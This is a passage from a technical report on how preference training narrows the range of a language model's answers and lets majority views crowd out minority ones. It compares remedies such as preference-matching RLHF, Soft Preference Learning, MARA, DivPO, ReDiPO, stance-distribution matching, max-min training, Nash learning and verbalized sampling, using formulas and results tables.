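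Training Olmo to imitate the human replies restored the variety, but 178 people with experience giving advice ranked the imitation models above the original in only about a quarter of blinded comparisons. The imitation models were often cynical when they challenged people and sometimes enabling when they comforted them. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether raters objected to the approach or to the wording. Still, a developer who trained on such rankings would reinforce the original model's tendency to reassure.

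### Three causes that look alike

A balanced answer or a liberal lean could come from pooled preferences, a developer's written policy, or the leanings of the reference model. Comparing a finished model's answers with the public's shows how closely they match, but it can't separate these causes. Separating them requires changing one while keeping the others fixed.

According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Meta said it wanted Llama 4 to articulate both sides of contentious issues. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and that AI companies have tuned their models using their own neutrality tests. In their experiment, GPT 5.4's default answers had a gap of 0.12 between the two sides' approval, which fell to 0.01 when the prompt asked for a paragraph from each side, with no further training. A both-sides answer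 is therefore not evidence that the preference data favored a compromise. To show that a neutrality policy caused a particular default, researchers would need a version of the model trained without it.

The best evidence on the influence of the leanings of the models that write the responses comes from Zhang and colleagues, who changed the responses available for comparison. When they sampled four responses to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included a survival-oriented one. They then tried to move models towards each of the four values with SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning and prompting. All four methods worked poorly with ordinary samples, even when these came from 21 different models. The methods worked much better when a single model was told to write four responses together that represented diverse values. Too little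 variety among the candidates can thus stop a model from learning a preference that many people hold. The experiment doesn't show how much of the lean in released models arose this way.

Some of the narrowing appears before preference training, or without it. In the Olmo 3 models that Kumar and colleagues tested, Healer replies rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after SFT and 78.2% after DPO, then ended at 74.0%. Lake and colleagues made the Llama 2 base model's stances more consistent by putting three example answers in its prompt. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the narrowing in book reviews to RLHF, but Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat differed in training data as well as training methods.

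The evidence that pooling human preferences has this effect in released models is weaker. Dierking and colleagues showed that one-sided training can produce a one-sided default, but they did not intend their experiment to describe released models. GPT-4, not people, supplied the preference labels for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied. In the study by Murthy and colleagues, the aligned model in every pair with enough valid answers to compare was trained on AI feedback. Both studies therefore provide little evidence about what happens when training combines the judgments of people who disagree.

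A reward model's bias doesn't always carry over to the model trained with it either. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Starling, a chat model based on Mistral, on 554 questions about countries. On average it rated 99.4% of other countries less favourably than the United States, but Starling itself did not seem to pick up this bias.

The closest link to human judges comes from Santurkar and colleagues, who noticed that the opinions of OpenAI's models fit the backgrounds of the InstructGPT contractors. The contractors were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or over. Older people were among the groups whose views the models matched worst, but the base models, which had not been trained on the contractors' feedback, also matched them poorly. OpenAI had not disclosed the data or judges used for its production models, so Santurkar and colleagues did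 not conclude that the contractors' views had caused the lean.

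## Methods that keep several answers alive

At β = 0.1, standard RLHF turns an 80/20 split in preferences into odds of about a million to one. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the penalty, the reward, the training pairs, the target distribution, the rule that combines people's preferences, or just the prompt. Some of these methods are meant to match the population's split, some to make all good answers equally likely, and others to protect whichever group is served worst. A method can therefore work as intended and still misrepresent how many people want each answer.

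### An entropy term in place of the KL penalty

Preference-matching RLHF, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, removes the reference model from the objective and rewards entropy instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)-\log\pi(y)\big],\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}}$$

If 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, the fitted reward gap is log(7/3), and the optimal policy suggests tea 70% of the time, regardless of the reference model's probabilities for the two drinks. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other regularizer has this property, apart from versions with extra terms that leave the optimum unchanged.

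With three or more possible responses, a policy can match the reward without matching the share of people who prefer each response. In the example where 60% of readers like long summaries best, 30% short ones and 10% medium ones, pooled comparisons give long summaries a reward about 0.66 above medium ones and 0.68 above short ones. The preference-matching policy then writes 49% long summaries, 25% short and 26% medium, even though only 10% of readers like medium ones best. This is much closer to a proportional spread than standard RLHF, which writes 99.8% long summaries, but pooling the comparisons still distorts the result.

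A more practical problem is that nearly all possible texts are meaningless. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. If a sensible text scored 20 points above a meaningless one, it would be about 500 million times as likely, but the meaningless texts together would still have nearly all the probability. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. (A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.) The effect on Llama-2-7B was much smaller: its perplexity was 7.15, against 5.48.

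Their remedy is to apply the entropy term only to text that the reference model finds reasonably likely, and the ordinary KL penalty to the rest:

$$\text{reward for } y=\begin{cases} r(y)-\log\pi(y) & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\ge\alpha\\[2pt] r(y)-\log\dfrac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The optimal policy still matches the reward among responses above the threshold. But the experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and a 100-token response almost never has a probability that high. The training code therefore presumably applied the threshold to individual tokens. If so, the proof about whole responses doesn't directly cover the trained models.

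To test the method, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and compared how the policy and the reward model divided probability between them. For Llama-2-7B, the average divergence between the two splits fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 with the method. For OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. These reductions of 29% and 41% were the largest among the three reward scales they tried. At the other scales, the best threshold reduced the divergence by 13% to 26%. The match was still far from exact, since a divergence of 1.57 is what results if the policy always gives a response to which the reward model assigns a 21% share.

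The trained models did not become more varied as measured by entropy, the paper's measure of variety. In the two best cases, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama and from 1.85 to 1.71 for OPT, while the average response more than doubled in length. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method may concentrate the policy on text above the threshold. Their experiments therefore show closer agreement with the reward model on pairs of texts, but not that a user would see a wider range of answers.

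### Separate weights for variety and closeness

Soft Preference Learning (SPL) keeps the reference model but gives the two parts of the KL penalty different weights. The objective that Slocum and colleagues use is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\alpha$ rewards entropy and $\beta$ penalizes responses that the reference model finds unlikely. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y$ to $y'$, the optimal odds are

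$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting α equal to β gives standard RLHF. At α = 1, the population's odds are no longer raised to a high power, so the output is proportional except for the influence of the reference model, and a small β keeps that influence weak. The table shows the effect when 70% of people prefer tea but the reference model suggests coffee nine times as often:

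| Method | α | β | How often the policy suggests tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 1 | 1 | 21% |
| Standard RLHF | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.8% |
| SPL | 0.2 | 0.1 | 96% |
| SPL | 1 | 0.1 | 65% |

The method also has a DPO form, which costs about the same to train as ordinary DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

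At the optimum, SPL acts like a sampling temperature of α/β on whole responses. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, so errors accumulate. If a high temperature gives each token a 1% chance of being nonsense, a 200-token story has an 87% chance of containing at least one nonsense token. A temperature on whole responses keeps their ranking by probability the same.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the HH-RLHF comparisons with β at 0.1 and α/β between 1 and 11. They compared SPL with DPO on nine pairs of measures, each pairing one of three quality measures with one of three variety measures. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling on all nine pairs, and it beat every sampling method they tried on six.

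In a separate test on mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. SPL helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest school-level problems, it outperformed DPO by 10% at 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result at 128. The more varied models did worse on a single attempt, so the gain depends on being able to check many answers.

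Although α = 1 is the proportional setting, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1. Quality declined as α rose, but the output never became mostly nonsense, probably because the DPO form trains only on pairs of real responses and never reaches the exact optimum. In theory, that optimum would produce mostly nonsense at α = 1 and β = 0.1, because odds of $10^{100}$ to 1 against a meaningless text under the reference model shrink to $10^{10}$ to 1, and meaningless texts vastly outnumber sensible ones.

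### Telling a minority from a mistake

Slocum and colleagues also give label noise as a reason to prefer a middle setting, and noise affects every method that tries to reproduce the split in the data. If judges choose response B over response A 20% of the time, a proportional policy gives B one time in five, even if every choice of B was a mistake. SPL with α = 0.2 gives B about one time in 1,000 if the reference model is neutral. That is a good result if the choices of B were mistakes, but it is majority capture if they reflect a real minority preference.

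No single value of α is right in both cases, so a proportional method has to distinguish the prompts that deserve several answers from those that don't. Xiao and colleagues require preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. They do not describe a way to identify those prompts, and their experiments apply the same objective to every prompt.

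Asking people to judge the same pair twice would help distinguish random errors from lasting disagreement. If judges make independent errors 20% of the time, a person gives the same answer both times in 68% of cases. If instead 20% of people consistently prefer B and nobody makes errors, everyone repeats their first answer. Ordinary preference datasets rarely contain these repeats. Even with them, someone would have to decide how to handle lasting disagreement over facts, since a person can be consistently wrong.

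### Equal rewards for good answers

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) comes from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. It leaves the training algorithm alone and changes the reward. For each batch of responses, the algorithm finds those that score at least a threshold $\tau$ and picks the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor, $z$. It then replaces the reward of every good response:

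$$\bar r(y)=\begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y)<\tau\\[2pt] r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) & \text{if } r(y)\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

A good response thus earns a bonus for being rarer than the anchor. Putting the new reward into the formula for the regularized optimum shows why the bonus has this size:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

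The right-hand side doesn't depend on $y$, so all good responses become equally likely. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the reference model, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.27 at β = 0.1 and 0.0027 at β = 0.001. The change takes two lines of code and needs no extra model, because the KL penalty already uses the reference probabilities.

MARA aims for an equal spread, which can be far from proportional. In the 80/20 example, the minority's response has a reward 1.39 below the majority's. If both rewards are above the threshold $\tau$, each response appears half the time. If only the majority's is above it, the minority's response remains at about one in a million. So $\tau$ determines whether a view gets an equal share or almost nothing, and the number of people who hold the view affects its share only through the reward.

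MARA also equalizes probability across individual texts, so an opinion with 100 times as many acceptable wordings as another gets 100 times as much probability. Long responses get especially large bonuses because each extra token makes a text less probable. MARA can therefore increase variety of wording more than variety of ideas.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tried it on the task of picking 1 or 2 at random, in which ordinary training almost always ended with a single answer. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often and got the format right as often as before. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a reward model, setting the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's scores. The table compares MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar algorithm, on a test set of creative requests:

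| Training | Reward from a second reward model | Variety of word sequences | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved quality and varied the wording, but it did not restore the embedding distance that training had removed. The count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so the small gain with reverse KL could easily be due to chance.

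MARA also helped a chemical language model find molecules that might work as drugs. The model found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than with the standard method, though their broad structures were about as varied as before. Equal treatment suits this task well, since a chemist wants many good candidates and doesn't need to represent a population's opinions.

### Training pairs that favour variety

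DPO learns only from the pairs it is given, so a developer can increase variety by choosing different pairs. In Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), Lanchantin and colleagues sample a pool of responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. The chosen response is the most unusual of those scoring near the top, and the rejected response is the most ordinary of those scoring near the bottom. The model then trains on these pairs with the usual DPO loss. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the response a low probability, that its words are rare in the pool, or that another language model picks it as different.

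"Diverse Preference Optimization" tests its method, DivPO, by asking models to invent a person with a name, birthplace and job. It measures variety as the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs. Online DPO averaged 8.5% across the three attributes, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 24.1%, and online DivPO 54.1%. The abstract's "45.6%" is the difference in percentage points between DivPO and DPO. Training and testing used the same single prompt, so this result doesn't show that the variety carries over to other requests.

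In a second task, which did use new prompts, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO produced 74.6% more unique words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. The full stories that Llama wrote from DivPO's lists contained only 15% more unique words than those it wrote from DPO's lists. The main burden is preparing the data, which required generating 100 responses to each training prompt and scoring them all with the reward model.

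Samuel and colleagues got almost no benefit from DivPO on general open-ended prompts. They argue that choosing among a chat model's own responses isn't enough, because post-training may have already removed most of the alternatives. When they asked Qwen3-4B to invent a monster for a game, all ten of its answers were translucent child spirits with names such as Hollow Echo and Glimmerwraith, so no method of choosing pairs from those answers could have included a different kind of monster.

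Their own method, ReDiPO, takes alternatives from the base model. For each prompt, they sample 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the chat model, and the chat model rewrites the base model's responses in its own style. Filters then remove unsafe or low-quality responses. The remaining responses each get a score for how different they are from their nearest neighbour:

$$D(y_i)=1-\max_{j\neq i}\ \mathrm{sim}(y_i,y_j)$$

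where sim is the similarity of the two responses' embeddings. ReDiPO pairs responses with similar quality scores and labels the more distinctive one as preferred. It keeps the quarter of the pairs with the largest differences in $D$ and trains the chat model on them with ordinary DPO. DivPO's chosen responses also score higher than its rejected ones, so its pairs teach quality and variety together. ReDiPO's pairs mostly isolate variety.

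The next table shows how many of ten responses were distinct on NoveltyBench:

| Model | Base | Chat | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

On Olmo, choosing pairs at random after the same filtering gave only 5.8 distinct answers, and skipping the rewriting gave 6.6. The choice of pairs therefore accounts for most of the gain, and the rewriting for a smaller part. The poor result for DivPO is tentative, because Samuel and colleagues used their own implementation and a different task from the one on which DivPO did well. Each result also comes from a single training run.

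ReDiPO modestly reduced quality. Llama followed checkable instructions on 68.4% of prompts after ReDiPO, down from 74.3%, compared with 60.4% after DivPO. Qwen's score on a conversation test fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10. All three models complied with harmful requests slightly less often. Training took at most about five hours on one graphics processor, in addition to generating the responses and paying for outside models to check safety and compute embeddings.

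A method can produce more varied answers but make the model less safe. Samuel and colleagues compared ReDiPO with DDPO, which gives pairs more weight when the preferred response is unusual. Qwen3-4B gave 6.8 distinct answers after DDPO and 5.9 after ReDiPO, but harmful requests succeeded 29.6% of the time after DDPO and 7.5% after ReDiPO.

DivPO and ReDiPO both reward a response for differing from the others in the pool, regardless of how many people hold the view it expresses. This is useful for inventing monsters and writing stories, but it is a poor way to represent a population's views. It is worse for factual questions, where the distinctive answer is often wrong. Samuel and colleagues trained only on brainstorming, creative writing and open questions, and they warn against using the method on factual tasks.

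### Setting the mix of views directly

If a developer knows how often each view should appear, training can include that mix as a target. Dierking and colleagues assign each response to a stance and add a second penalty to the RLHF objective. In this report's notation, it becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)$$

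Here $p_\pi$ is the distribution of stances in the policy's output, $q$ is the target mix, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the new penalty. They prove that the optimal mix of stances is a compromise between the target and the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce:

$$p^*(s)\ \propto\ p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\,q(s)^{a},\qquad a=\frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}$$

Only the frequency of each stance changes. Among the responses that express one stance, the policy keeps the same proportions as under ordinary RLHF, so it still favors well-written arguments over poor ones.

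The new penalty has to be much stronger than the KL penalty to have a visible effect. Suppose the target is the population's 80/20 split and β is 0.1. With $\lambda$ also at 0.1, the minority's stance appears in only about one in 2,000 responses. It appears in 7% of responses with $\lambda$ at 1, and 18% with $\lambda$ at 10. For a fixed $\lambda$, weakening the KL penalty can no longer make the stance disappear. At $\lambda$ = 1, its share falls only to about 6% as β approaches zero.

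The practical version, stance-distribution matching, addresses the objection about noise by applying the new penalty only to prompts that a language-model judge identifies as calling for several views. For each of these prompts, the policy generates several responses, and a second judge places each response on a scale between two opposing values. A factual question can keep a single answer, provided the first judge classifies it as factual.

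Dierking and colleagues pool the stance ratings from all the relevant prompts, because estimating the mix for each prompt would require many samples. A policy can therefore meet the target by always answering one question from an individualist position and another from a collectivist one. They consider matching the mix across prompts a more natural goal than matching it on each prompt, since it doesn't require a model to change its view when someone repeats a question. But a minority that cares about one particular question may never see its answer to that question.

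In a preliminary test, a Llama 3 8B model was rewarded for favouring one side of a cultural contrast and given a target mix of stances for a different contrast. In both settings tested, the model moved to the rewarded side on the first contrast, and its mix of stances on the second moved closer to the target. The test didn't involve real people's preferences. The method adds the expense of two AI judges to training, and the developer still has to choose which views to include and what share each should have.

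### Other rules for combining preferences

Most of the methods above either keep a single pooled reward or replace it with a target that the developer chooses. Another approach changes how training combines people's preferences.

#### Protecting the worst-served group

Max-min training gives each group $g$ its own reward, $r_g$, and maximizes the average reward of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

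Chakraborty and colleagues find groups of annotators by alternating between assigning annotators to groups and refitting a separate reward model for each group. This requires data on which annotator made each judgment.

In the GPT-2 experiment, short, positive film reviews suited both groups. When no response suits everyone, a max-min policy can either spread across several responses or settle on a compromise. Suppose one group of readers values long summaries at 4, another values short ones at 4, and both value medium ones at 1. Without a KL penalty, the best max-min policy writes long and short summaries half the time each, which gives both groups an average of 2. If a third group values only medium summaries, at 1, the policy always writes medium summaries, because any other mix would leave that group with less.

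Max-min training gives a group of 1% as much influence as one of 50%, so it protects minorities but does not produce proportional output. A few careless or malicious annotators could also form a "group" that the policy then has to satisfy.

Another difficulty is that comparisons show only the differences between a group's rewards. Adding 4 to all the rewards of the group that likes medium summaries wouldn't change any of its choices. But the group would no longer count as the worst served, and the best policy would switch from all medium summaries to half long and half short. The best policy can therefore depend on how the developer chooses to put different groups' rewards on a common scale.

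#### Lotteries that win by majority

Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent in pairwise comparisons:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

Voting theorists call the solution a *maximal lottery* because it can be a random choice among several options. In the earlier cycle of red, green and blue, it gives each colour a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries as a goal for alignment partly because they handle such cycles.

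The lottery isn't random when there is a Condorcet winner, meaning a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. A policy that always gives this response wins more than half of its comparisons with any other policy. The solution is therefore to give the Condorcet winner every time, whether its majority is 51% or 99%.

Nash learning removes some of the distortions of a pooled score but does not prevent majority capture. In the colour example, it always answers blue, whether or not green and navy are available. In the example where a poor option made the compromise C overtake the majority's favourite A, Nash learning would have stayed with A. But if medium summaries beat each of the other two lengths with 50.3% of the votes, it writes only medium ones.

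A KL penalty softens this result. With two responses, an 80/20 split and a neutral reference model, the regularized Nash policy gives the majority's response at odds of $e^{0.3/\beta}$ to 1. That is 95% of the time at β = 0.1 and nearly always at β = 0.01. The 95% figure matches IPO's when the split is known. Training is more demanding because the policy needs an opponent that improves along with it. Slocum and colleagues note that such methods can yield proportional output under some conditions but require complex multi-agent reinforcement learning.

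#### Estimating how many people hold each view

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes population-proportional alignment, which aims to represent each view in the output in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Ordinary comparison data don't directly record what fraction of people hold each view, so the method infers which population splits are consistent with the pairwise results.

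Pairwise comparisons sometimes determine what share of people rank each response first. Anyone who ranks a response first must prefer it to every alternative, so the share who rank it first can't exceed its lowest vote share across all pairs. In the colour example, this limit is 60% for blue, 40% for red and zero for green. The limits add up to 100%, so 60% of people must rank blue first and 40% must rank red first.

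In other cases, the data are consistent with a wide range of first-choice shares. In the earlier example, 60% of people rank three responses A, C, B and 40% rank them B, C, A. Suppose that in a second population, 40% rank them A, B, C, 20% rank them A, C, B and 40% rank them C, B, A. In both populations, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 60% prefer C to B. A proportional policy should give B 40% of the time in the first population and never in the second, but the comparisons are identical. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the two populations. The developer would need to ask people for their first choice or record which judgments came from the same person.

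### Asking the model for several answers

All these methods require access to the training process. *Verbalized Sampling*, which attributes part of mode collapse to raters' preference for typical text, offers a remedy that works on a finished model. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of just one joke, and then picks one of the five at random.

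A collapsed model that is asked repeatedly for one joke usually gives the same joke each time. When a user asks for five at once, the model writes each joke with the earlier ones in its context, and repeating one would be a poor response to the request. The paper reports that this method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, and that more capable models benefited more. Writing answers together also helped in the five-country experiment by Zhang, Milli and colleagues.

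This variety takes extra computation on every request, since the model has to write five answers to supply one. Results also depend on what the model can still produce when asked. Samuel and colleagues found that prompting their small chat models for diverse answers gave much less variety than ReDiPO did.

For questions of opinion, the stated probabilities need separate checking. When a model assigns 60% to one view and 40% to another, it is generating those numbers as text, and nothing in the method ties them to a survey. The prompt also works just as well on factual questions, where it can elicit several wrong answers alongside the right one, so the user has to judge whether a question deserves more than one answer.
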